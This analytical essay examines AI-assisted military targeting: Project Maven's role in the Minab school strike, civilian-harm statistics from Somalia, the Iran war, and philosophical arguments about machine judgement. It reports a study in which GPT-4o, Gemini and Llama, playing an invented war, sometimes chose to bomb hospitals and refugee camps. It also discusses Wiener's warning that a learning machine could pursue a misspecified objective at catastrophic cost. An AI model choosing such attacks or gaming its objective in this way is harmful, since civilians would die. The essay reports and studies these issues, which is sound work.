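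Maven may also have made the false label more convincing. An officer who sees a site in the database and then sees Maven recommend it may think two sources support the label, even if Maven took it from the same database. That would fit the reported overconfidence at Central Command, though nobody has said publicly that any officer reasoned this way.

Albergotti argues the opposite, that more AI could have prevented the strike. A program that compared satellite images might have noticed the wall and the new entrance, and an internet search might have found the school. This is plausible, but a person had already noticed the change in 2019. The military mainly lacked a way to add that discovery to the target database. An image-comparison program would have failed in the same way if it had stored its findings in another tool that wasn't connected to the database.

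### Did the number of targets cut the checking?

This claim has better support. CNN's sources link the bypassed warnings directly to the rush for targets, and Bloomberg's sources mention compressed timelines. The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

American doctrine also has an optional step, target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It remains unclear whether Central Command skipped it.

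Even so, 1,000 targets are few enough to check. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare old and new pictures of a site and search for it online, 21 people working 12-hour shifts could check them all in two days. The haste was largely a choice, because the United States and Israel decided when to start the war, and a naval base, unlike a missile launcher, cannot move.

Finding 21 good analysts might have been harder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

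Maven's part in the strike was indirect. EconoTimes reports that Maven cut the time needed to work on target lists from hours to minutes. Staff could have used the saved time to check old entries, but if CNN's sources are right, commanders wanted more targets instead.

### Did the cuts to civilian protection matter?

In 2025 the Pentagon cut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 staff to nine, according to The Intercept (2026). Wes Bryant, who led the centre's work on assessing civilian harm, told AP that the cuts stopped it from updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Bloomberg's sources say specialists in civilian harm did not assess the Minab site before the attack, and Bloomberg links this partly to the cuts.

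The cuts probably removed one of the last chances to notice the error, but they cannot have created it. The wall went up by 2016, Congress directed the creation of the centre in late 2022, and Bryant himself says that people at the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there. The centre had about two years at full strength to get the school into the right database, and nobody did. The evidence does not establish a former Pentagon official's claim to AP that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

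Bryant lost his job in the cuts, so he is not a neutral witness. But Central Command's leaders also defended the wider civilian-harm programme. In a memo that Defense One (2026) quoted in August, they told Hegseth's staff that it had "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal". The Army's acting secretary had called the programme redundant, but the commanders' opinion should carry more weight, since they had used the programme in their own operations and gained nothing obvious by praising something Hegseth wanted to shrink.

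### Was it a war crime?

A working school is a civilian object, and the duty of distinction forbids attacks on it. An honest mistake can excuse attackers only if they first did everything feasible to verify the target. It is hard to argue that they did so in Minab, where the wall was visible from space and an American analyst had already spotted the change.

Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch both concluded in March that the United States broke the law. Amnesty found that the US had failed to take all feasible precautions. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch (2026) said the violation "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", even if nobody meant to hit a school.

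The UN mission went further in September. Its members are independent experts whom the UN Human Rights Council appointed to investigate abuses in Iran, and their report also accuses the Iranian government of crimes against humanity. They found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to an AP report in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). They also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and was not hit by a stray missile or damaged by an explosion at the base. This means that the Americans aimed at the building, but not necessarily that they knew it was a school.

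The mission's case rests on recklessness. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as calling the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". Roughly, a negligent officer fails to notice a risk that a careful one would have seen, while a reckless officer knows about the risk and goes ahead. The reported warnings matter because a commander who read that the intelligence was severely out of date and approved the strike anyway looks reckless. One who saw only a confident recommendation from Maven looks closer to negligent, which may give officers another reason to stress their trust in the software.

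"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission's report is not legally binding. The White House replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, citing the council's alleged bias against America. In the replies quoted by Gulf News, neither disputed the evidence about the old database entry.

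### What has changed in Maven

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says the software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information, including about civilian activity near a target, and follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

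These changes address the right problem. They lend some support to Albergotti's view that software could have caught the error, but they also imply that Maven lacked adequate checks of this kind on 28 February.

A flag for a specific problem, such as "This naval building has a playground," should work better than the old warnings about an entry's age. If most entries for Iran were years old, an age warning would have appeared on most of them, so reviewers couldn't have used it to identify the dangerous ones. A specific flag is much harder to dismiss, but a commander in a hurry could still do so. It would therefore protect people better if it blocked approval until an analyst had resolved it.

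Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it detects a school where the record shows a naval base, a person has to change the record. Until someone does, any other system or headquarters that uses the database will receive the old label.

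## Has AI-assisted targeting spared civilians or won wars?

No public evidence shows that AI-assisted targeting has reduced civilian deaths overall. The best data come from Somalia, where deaths rose after Maven arrived, though looser strike rules could explain much of the rise. American forces hit targets in Iran at record speed, but the war is still unresolved nine months later.

### The claim that AI saves lives

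Many attacks on civilians begin with a mistake about who or what is at the target, so a staff with better information should make fewer such mistakes. People who built Maven make this argument with great confidence. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that one of them blamed Google's resistance to the project for the deaths of ten civilians in a 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which did not involve Maven. Another, who had seen Americans fire on their own side in 2011, said that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot".

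Both were defending their own work, but the mechanism is plausible. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), from the research organisation CNA, drew on thousands of past incidents to identify how civilians were harmed. In one, a pilot matched a reported threat to the wrong location and fired on civilians and friendly troops. Software that keeps each report attached to the right coordinates could prevent that mistake.

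Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool for finding civilian buildings near a target. An operator picks a radius and a set of databases, and the program searches that circle for schools, hospitals and homes. It always searches the global no-strike list. Because that list can be out of date, users can add phone locations, recent photographs or aid workers' reports.

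The protection depends on those settings. If an operator chooses a radius of 50 metres, the program will not report a clinic 80 metres away. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, says that armed forces rarely ask for protective features in AI tools and therefore don't get them. Crootof argues that the US military already has the tools to reduce harm and that the real flaw is its process for selecting targets.

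### A farmer and a van

In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book about Project Maven, describes a case in which US forces were about to strike a field that a farmer was walking across. The software spotted the farmer very quickly, while the people watching took about 40 seconds. They still called off the strike in time, so the software may have made no difference, but it could have saved the farmer's life if there had been less time.

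Spotting someone sooner can also lead to an attack. On 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the hideout of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars analysis that draws on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and blew off the right hand of their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat says they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press.

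The Pentagon rejected this account in 2020, saying the men were combatants who had ignored warning shots. NPR sued for the confidential report behind that finding, and its *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes how thin the evidence was. The warning shots landed 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. A pilot had taken a second explosion as a sign of weapons on board, but investigators could not establish what had exploded. The report's own analyst recommended compiling a file of intelligence on the men, and Central Command later found no record that anyone had done so.

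Central Command opened a second review and said in NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024) that it was close to finishing. According to Shabibi, Central Command never released the results.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road. People had about a minute to judge the men inside, and they decided the men were hostile. Had the van carried gunmen, the same detection might have saved American soldiers a few hundred metres away. Without Maven, the soldiers might still have noticed the van moments later and fired. A model can be very accurate at finding vehicles and still not help people judge whether the occupants are hostile, which was the question that mattered to Barakat.

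### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases can't show whether such detections save more civilians than they endanger. Shabibi tried to find out using numbers from Somalia, where Maven's models arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people.

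Airwars and The Intercept published the analysis in November 2026. It compares alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven's arrival and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures; the deaths per strike and the last column are calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
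| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, or 35 more than before. The higher rate accounts for the other 19.

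Chance could explain the higher rate. If the fractions in the last row represent about 9 of the 64 strikes and 31 of the 153, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in four even if the underlying rate had stayed the same. Deaths per strike vary even more by chance, since a single strike can kill a dozen people.

The version in The Intercept is headlined *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which is true but could lead readers to assume that AI caused the rise. Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and acknowledges in the article that establishing AI's role is nearly impossible because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

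### Why the comparison cannot isolate AI

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, American forces could strike only with "near certainty" that no civilians would be harmed. Good Morning America reported that the new standard was "reasonable certainty". Donald Bolduc, who led US special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for who could be a target "changed dramatically". According to Airwars, Thomas Waldhauser, the general who commanded all US forces in Africa, said in April 2017 that he would keep the stricter standard, so it is unclear how far the new rule changed practice. But Waldhauser no longer needed the White House to approve each strike.

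The timing also counts against Maven as the main cause. Airwars found no increase in strikes until July 2017, and then counted 30 in a few months. So the escalation began about five months before the software arrived, and perhaps half of the 64 "before" strikes took place after the rules had changed. Amnesty International's yearly totals, reported by the Mail & Guardian, show a similar rise, from 14 strikes in 2016 to at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018. The largest increase was in 2017, when Maven was present for only the last few weeks.

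For part of the "after" period, nobody was using Maven. Its early models processed each frame of video separately, so the boxes on the screen flickered as the software lost and regained objects. Kraus writes that the special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some use from it, although more than half of its detections were still wrong. Software in that condition is unlikely to have caused a large share of the deaths or prevented many.

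The number of recorded deaths also depends on who counts them. In March 2019, US Africa Command claimed that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. On the same day, Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) alleged 14 civilian deaths in five of those strikes. If outside investigators looked harder after 2017, the recorded toll could have risen faster than the real one. It could also have risen more slowly, since the Council on Foreign Relations observed in 2019 that civilian deaths were becoming harder to track.

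The new rules probably explain more of the rise than the early models do. But Maven's supporters have published no figures showing a fall in civilian deaths there or anywhere else.

### Fewer deaths per strike, more deaths in total

Suppose Maven's models have improved so much since 2017 that they really do make each strike safer. Total harm could still rise, because

total deaths = number of strikes × deaths per strike

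| | Strikes | Deaths per strike | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| New method | 400 | 0.3 | 120 |

If strikes rose from 100 to 400 while civilian deaths per strike fell 40%, from 0.5 to 0.3, total civilian deaths would rise from 50 to 120. A spokesperson could truthfully cite the lower rate while a human rights group cited the higher total. To keep the total at 50, deaths per strike would have to fall to 0.125. In Somalia, where strikes rose by a factor of 2.4, the rate would have had to fall from 0.39 to 0.16 to keep total deaths constant.

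Software that makes targets easier to find gives commanders a reason to strike more of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, who thinks AI could help protect civilians, cited a Washington Post investigation of Israel's strikes in Gaza. It found that Israel used AI tools to generate new targets and keep up the pace of its strikes after it had used up a list compiled over years.

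However, more strikes are not always worse for civilians. Deptula, the retired general who also ran the early air war in Afghanistan, told the magazine about a night when strict rules led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asked how many people died as a result. An air strike may also replace a ground assault that would have killed more civilians. If an extra 300 strikes end a war six months early, they may save far more people than they kill, but this defence depends on the strikes having a military effect.

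### An unfinished war in Iran

The first weeks of the Iran campaign looked successful. On the first day, a strike killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. Klare reports that, by the White House's count in April, the 13,000 targets of the first 38 days included more than 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air defence sites and 1,450 industrial sites. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, cites Admiral Cooper's statement that US forces achieved their military objectives in under 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region.

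AI also seems to have protected American crews, a benefit that doesn't depend on striking more targets. Brennan cites Michael Conley, the head of Air Force special operations, who credited AI with cutting the time it takes to get intelligence into the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

But "degrading" is a low bar. In June, Turse (2026) judged in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that Trump had achieved none of the war's stated goals. Faster targeting had also used up most of the military's target list. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that the list "had been mostly exhausted", but O'Connor wrote in late November that Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces and the few tankers willing to enter the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively under blockade.

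Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". A count of targets is easy to produce every day, and it always goes up. Jim Mattis, a former defence secretary, made the same criticism, saying that targetry is no substitute for strategy. In defence of the AI systems, O'Connor cites former officials who say that the systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

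These officials may well be right about the software. The United States failed to win in Korea and Vietnam long before Maven existed, so another disappointing war is little evidence that the program works poorly. It does count against the promise that speed would bring victory. Feldstein's suggestion that speed misled leaders is harder to prove. American officials boasted about tempo in public, but nobody has published what Trump's advisers expected when they recommended the war, or whether they would have advised against it with 300 targets on the first day instead of 1,000.

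Ukraine is a more favourable case for the technology. According to Kraus, the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven from May 2022 to pass on the positions of Russian forces, sending 70 on some days and 267 on one day. Ukraine was trying to stop an invading army, so each gun or depot destroyed served its aim directly. As in Somalia, though, several things changed at once. The United States also gave Ukraine precise long-range rockets, and a target list would have been much less useful without them.

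### What records would allow a fair test?

A fair test would first need to identify which strikes used AI. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, during the wave of more than 85 strikes for which Maven had helped to find targets. The US military acknowledged killing a civilian and sent the family a letter of condolence. But when reporters asked about AI, a spokesperson said there was no indication that anyone had used it, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that none of the hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments the group has reviewed looked into the technology used to choose the target.

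The missing information should be fairly easy to keep. Manson told Hendrix that, as people had put it to her, systems like Maven tag every piece of data so that investigators can trace it later. For each strike, the military could record:

- what the software detected or recommended, and which version of the model was running
- how long people spent on the decision and how many other sources they checked
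- the type of target, the weapon, the strike rules in force and how many people lived nearby
- the civilian harm that investigators found afterwards, preferably without knowing whether AI had played a part

A military should keep the same records for strikes it calls off as for strikes it carries out. Otherwise the data will include the software's failures but not the cases where it helped spare a civilian, such as a farmer in a field.

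The test also needs strikes made without AI for comparison. To detect a fall in the share of harmful strikes from one in five to one in seven with the usual statistical confidence, researchers would need roughly 680 strikes of each kind. There were 217 strikes in total over the four years in Somalia. There were thousands in Iran, but Hudson writes in a commentary for Foreign Policy in Focus that Maven supported almost all of them, which leaves almost none made without AI for comparison.

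Armed forces could get around this by introducing a new feature at some headquarters a few months before others. They could also run a model without showing its output to the people choosing targets, and later check whether that output would have alerted them to the civilians they hit. This second method would put nobody at extra risk because it would not change any strikes.

No record of this kind would settle the strategic question, because each war happens only once. A staff could at least write down beforehand what it expects a month of strikes to achieve, such as 50 tankers a week passing through the strait, and then compare that with what happened. Lewis thinks this habit matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision, since a military that never checks the effects of its AI tools can't tell whether they are making things better or worse.

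In Somalia, by contrast, US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*. As a result, its announcement of a strike on 29 November gave little more than the date and place.

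## Do learned systems understand human consequences?

A model can learn from the deaths a strike causes only if somebody records them, and armed forces often don't. People have long argued that computers should therefore have no part in deciding who may die, and they are partly right. A system may fail to account for human consequences because its objective leaves them out, and engineers can correct that. It is harder to know whether a system could understand a death as a person does, and the answer may matter more for who should decide than for how good the system's advice is.

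### The argument

Critics word the argument in different ways, but it usually runs like this:

1. A learned system optimises a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as the number of launchers destroyed.
2. Deaths, grief and the political aftermath affect its output only if somebody has encoded them.
3. To judge whether an attack is proportionate, one has to grasp what those things mean.
4. So a learned system should neither make that judgement nor shape it.

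Suppose an electricity substation powers a coastal radar, and software ranks targets by how long each strike would disable the radar. The substation gets a high score. A hospital on the same power line doesn't change that score, because the score doesn't account for hospitals.

The first premise is true of training, which reduces a measurable loss, but a trained model isn't necessarily maximising anything when it answers a question. The second is true of the substation software but much weaker for language models, because their training text includes obituaries, war memoirs and human rights reports, even though nobody wrote a variable for grief into them. The third depends on what "grasp" means. The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise that anything that shapes a judgement must be able to make it.

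### Wiener's war-game machine

The classic statement of the first premise is in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener started from programs that played draughts. Such a program scored each move by weighting factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement. Between games it reviewed its record and adjusted the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it.

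Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day control the button in a nuclear war. They would have to train on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a policy that earned a "nominal victory on points" but sacrificed everything the country cared about, including national survival. The COA-GPT experiment had a small flaw of this kind, since a plan that lost nine units could score the same as one that lost two.

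Wiener rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. A more inventive machine will score points in more ways that its designers never considered. He illustrated the danger with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

He also worried that a machine might act so fast that the people able to switch it off wouldn't realize in time that they should. They would be like a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but still fall over because the brain gets no signals about where the legs are. An officer with a few minutes for each target has the same problem.

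None of this depends on whether the machine has feelings. A machine with feelings, like a human general, could care deeply about its country and still destroy it by following the wrong rules for victory.

### Three complaints that people run together

The claim that a system doesn't understand consequences can mean three different things. Its objective may ignore them, it may predict them wrongly, or it may never have experienced anything like them.

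As long as the score counts only radar hours, it leaves out the hospital. The ranking would stay the same even if another program in the same headquarters predicted the effects of the power cut perfectly.

Now suppose the developers subtract points for civilian deaths. The program counts only the people an explosion would kill, and because nobody works at the substation at night, it predicts no deaths. The prediction leaves out patients whose ventilators will stop when the hospital's generator runs out of fuel.

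Even if the developers fix that too, and the program now predicts 12 deaths, has predicted accurately in the past, and counts the deaths heavily in its score, it has still never been ill, frightened or bereaved.

| Complaint | Evidence that would test it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The objective ignores deaths | Change only the expected deaths and see whether the recommendation changes | Add a penalty or a limit to the objective |
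| The predictions are wrong | Compare them with what investigators find after strikes | Better data, or use only where predictions have proved accurate |
| The system lacks experience | No agreed test | No known engineering remedy; people keep the decision |

Adding a penalty is easy, but choosing its size is not. Suppose the software calculates

score = military value − λ × expected civilian deaths

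where λ (lambda) is the number of points each death costs. Bombing the substation has a military value of 10 and would kill 12 people. Bombing the radar itself has a value of 7 and would kill one. If λ is 0.2, the substation wins by 7.6 to 6.8. If λ is 0.3, the radar wins by 6.7 to 6.4. Whoever sets λ has made much of the moral judgement before any target appears on the screen. The law also asks a different question, which is whether the harm from a particular attack is excessive, however well that attack scores against others.

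Many of the known failures had little to do with lived experience. If the reports about Minab are right, the target database listed a school as part of a naval base, and even an officer who had lost a child would have read the same false entry.

### Can a machine guess what an enemy will do?

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, told the Carnegie Council (2021) in a discussion of his book *I, Warbot* that biological minds had made every decision about war so far. He expected machines to take over many tactical decisions, and perhaps some of a commander's work of coordinating separate battles. But he expected people to stay involved in strategy for the rest of his lifetime, because strategy depends on judging what the enemy intends, predicting how hard it will fight for what it holds, and knowing what one's own side wants. He said machines struggled with these questions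 because answering them takes creativity, imagination and empathy.

Having a body and emotions may help in predicting how an enemy will react. Someone who has been afraid, or has had a home to defend, can ask what they would do in the enemy's place. But this works badly when the enemy is very different from them, and people can also predict feelings they have never had. For example, a doctor who has never had kidney stones knows how much they hurt. A machine's lack of emotion is therefore a reason to test its predictions about an enemy, but it doesn't show that they will be worse than a general's.

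Payne was speaking before chatbots became common, and has since tested language models in simulated crises. He was open to using machines in strategy, and compared the teams he had in mind to chess players who try out moves on a computer before choosing one. He said there would have to be a "firebreak" between theatre operations and strategy where people take over, but that it wasn't clear where.

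### Judgement and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more worried about what computers did to the people who used them. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) wrote about the programs that selected targets in Vietnam and ran war games in the Pentagon. Teams of programmers had patched these programs together over many years. By the time the military used them, most of the programmers had left and no one understood any program as a whole. Officials therefore based decisions on criteria that nobody could state, and they could not change the criteria much without breaking the program.

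Weizenbaum contrasted these systems with Mathlab, a program that did applied mathematics. Unless the program had a bug, a user who rejected Mathlab's answer was disagreeing with a known mathematical theory, whereas an officer who rejected a computer's target had no theory to dispute. Weizenbaum's father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could read the text, imagine its author and disagree. The Pentagon's programs had no author in this sense, and he concluded that responsibility had "altogether evaporated".

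The description fits learned systems even better, since nobody writes their parameters. But it is too strong about responsibility. Reason's *Killer Robots* cites legal scholars who argue that states and commanders can be held responsible for the crimes of autonomous weapons, much as they are for those of the forces under their command. A court would then have someone to try, but an officer at a screen would still have no reasoning from the system to question.

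Weizenbaum went further in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. According to Just Tech's summary, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding, which is computation, from choosing, which takes judgement and can draw on emotions. He thought computers should never make important decisions, because they would always lack compassion and wisdom. Buchanan (1976) replied in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* that a program is less dangerous if it can show its reasoning. This is a good reply for a program built from explicit rules, but a language model's stated reasons for ranking a target first may not be what produced the ranking.

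Weizenbaum borrowed a phrase from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that the Pentagon's planners in Vietnam "did not judge; they calculated". The blog post *The Consequences Of Materialist-Scientism As Founded In Scientific Utilitarianism Led To Vietnam* (2021) reprints her example. Even if planners calculate an 80 percent chance that an action won't start a general war, she argues, that doesn't mean they may take it, because the risk is too enormous.

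One possible reply is that the calculation should include the size of the loss as well as its probability. If a general war would be a thousand times as bad as the action is good, a 20% chance of war is too high. This corrects the mistake of looking only at the odds, but someone still has to supply the figure of a thousand, and Arendt called the risk incalculable as well as enormous. She added that even a gambler needs to know what losing would mean in daily life.

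Arendt's planners were people with bodies and families, so people evidently don't always draw on their experience of life. Distance can also keep them from drawing on it, as with Weizenbaum's bomber pilot, who never sees the village or the burned children.

Some critics think a system must have experiences to understand human consequences. Human Rights Watch objects that autonomous weapons are not alive, and so cannot grasp or respect "the true value of a human life". This objection is more convincing as a claim about what a person is owed before somebody kills them than as a prediction that such weapons will make worse mistakes, which would need evidence about mistakes.

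### Arkin's robots and Asaro's objection

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in a 2009 book that a machine without fear or anger might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. If a car drives towards a checkpoint without slowing down, a frightened soldier may shoot a family whose brakes have failed. A robot could hold fire until the threat was clear, because no soldier would die if it were blown up.

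*On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) describes how Arkin's machine would work. Programmers would translate the law and the commander's orders into rules forbidding certain actions. An "ethical governor" would then check each action and block any that broke the rules. Jakob Kellenberger, a former president of the ICRC, granted that a robot could be more cautious than a person, but asked what would happen if nobody could program it reliably.

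There is good evidence that fear contributes to civilian deaths. The US Navy's investigation of the USS Vincennes disaster found that the ship's data correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members under stress misread it as a descending fighter. Arkin's argument is weaker for officers who approve targets from a distant headquarters, because they are in less danger, although they can still be angry about recent losses. Removing anger from these decisions may also remove mercy, and a machine would still recommend striking a school if its data wrongly listed the school as a military target.

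Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, doubts that anyone can turn the law into rules of this kind. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under ICRC guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. To apply this test to a man with a rifle at a roadside, the software must work out whether he is a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding sheep. If it wrongly classifies him as a fighter, the governor will let the shot through.

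In 2012 Asaro also wrote that no known algorithm could weigh contradictory points of view as judges do. That claim has dated badly, because current language models can argue either side of such a case quite well. But Asaro's main argument does not depend on what machines can do. He separates the empirical question of whether a machine could perform acceptably from the moral question of whether it should make such decisions at all. In his account, the law requires a person to deliberate about the human cost, so a machine would not be an acceptable substitute however well it performed.

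This position is coherent, but if a machine killed fewer civilians than people do, refusing to let it decide would mean more deaths. The position also differs from the argument that machines lack understanding, because it would still apply to a machine that understood everything.

Asaro also says that a badly trained person who has to approve a stream of targets without enough time or information "may be no better than an automaton". He accepts that software can help people reach legal judgements, provided they still examine the evidence themselves.

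### Which targets do language models choose?

If asked what would happen if somebody bombed a substation, a current language model will probably mention ventilators, water pumps, spoiled medicines and public anger. Wiener's draughts program could do nothing like this. Learned systems can now represent these consequences, but a model can describe a harm well and still give it little weight when it recommends an action.

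In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Oxford researcher Drinkall (2025) tested which actions OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 chose in an invented air war. In each run, one model played all six countries, and the war began when "Oceana" attacked "Eastland". Each day for 14 days, every country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, as well as sending messages. Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which may or may not be lawful. Each model had 30 runs, with ten set in the Middle East, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the South China Sea.

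| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with any civilian strike | About 67% | About 33% | About 17% |
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Civilian strikes per run that had any | 5.2 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |

The third row is calculated from the two above it. Runs with any attack on civilians had about five on average, whichever model was playing. The models differed mainly in how often their runs included any such attack. Only Llama and Gemini differed by a statistically significant amount in civilian strikes per run, and the region made no significant difference. The models barely differed on dual-use targets.

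The models attacked civilian targets far less often than random choice would have. Six countries taking three actions a day for 14 days would take 252 actions, and if they picked at random, about 43 of those would be strikes on civilian targets. Even Llama chose fewer than a tenth as many. The models clearly responded to the difference between a hospital and an airbase. But the law forbids every deliberate attack on a hospital, and a headquarters could not accept an adviser that proposed even an occasional one.

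Drinkall also estimated how many people each kind of strike would kill by averaging the civilian deaths in three of the deadliest recorded attacks on each type of target between 2015 and 2024. This gave 5 deaths for a bridge and 221 for a residential area. By this measure, the average civilian or dual-use strike that Llama chose would kill 28.4 people, compared with 17.6 for Gemini. The average across all models rose from 16.5 in the first four days to 27.7 in the last five. The estimates are rough, as Drinkall says, and the paper gives a refugee camp 86 deaths in one list and 64 in another, so the counts of strikes are more reliable evidence.

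The models had enough information to foresee the harm from these strikes. According to its description, the refugee camp strike would cause "extensive civilian harm", and each model was instructed to act as if real lives were at stake. A model may have given this information too little weight. Or it may have been continuing a story, since its briefing described Oceana as ready to escalate, and aggressors in stories often bomb cities. The clustering of civilian strikes fits the story explanation, because the model playing each country received a summary of earlier events before acting, and one atrocity may have made another seem a natural next step. The clustering could also reflect retaliation. Drinkall collected a short statement of reasons for each choice but left the analysis for later work.

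As he acknowledges, making half the available options strikes may have encouraged violence, and without human players for comparison, nobody can tell whether officers would have done better. The models are also old, and none was adapted for military use. The results are therefore weak evidence of what Maven would recommend today. They do support his practical conclusion that a military choosing between models is also choosing how often its software will propose attacks on civilians.

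### What behaviour can and cannot show

A more direct test would be to run the same scenario twice with one fact changed. In one version the hospital near the target is full, and in the other it has been evacuated. If the recommendation stays the same, the patients probably have no influence on it. By varying the number of patients, testers can estimate λ, the weight the model gives each patient, from its recommendations alone. They could also compare the model's forecasts of deaths with the deaths in real cases.

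Behaviour reveals only what a system does under the conditions tested. In Drinkall's runs, for example, Gemini did not attack civilians in the first four days, but in the last five it did so on about 13% of the days played. A tester who stopped after four days would have reported that it never attacked civilians.

No test of this kind can show whether a system experiences anything it describes. Weizenbaum discussed a program that imitated a paranoid patient, and argued that the resemblance alone taught nobody anything about paranoia. People usually take each other's words as a sign of feeling, partly because they have similar bodies. A language model has learned from millions of human descriptions of grief, so it would write movingly about grief whether or not it felt anything. It is reasonable to doubt that it does, but a benchmark score is not evidence either way.

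### People work from stand-ins too

Military staffs used measurable stand-ins for things that are hard to measure, such as the body count in Vietnam, long before they had machine learning. According to research cited by Drinkall, an American attack in Iraq in 2003 needed approval from the defence secretary or the president if planners expected it to kill 30 civilians, and the threshold for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008 was reportedly 35. In *Warbots*, a review of Payne's book, Salisbury (2021) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer model that the KGB developed from 1979 to warn of an American nuclear attack. It processed more than 40,000 measures as a stand-in for what American leaders intended.

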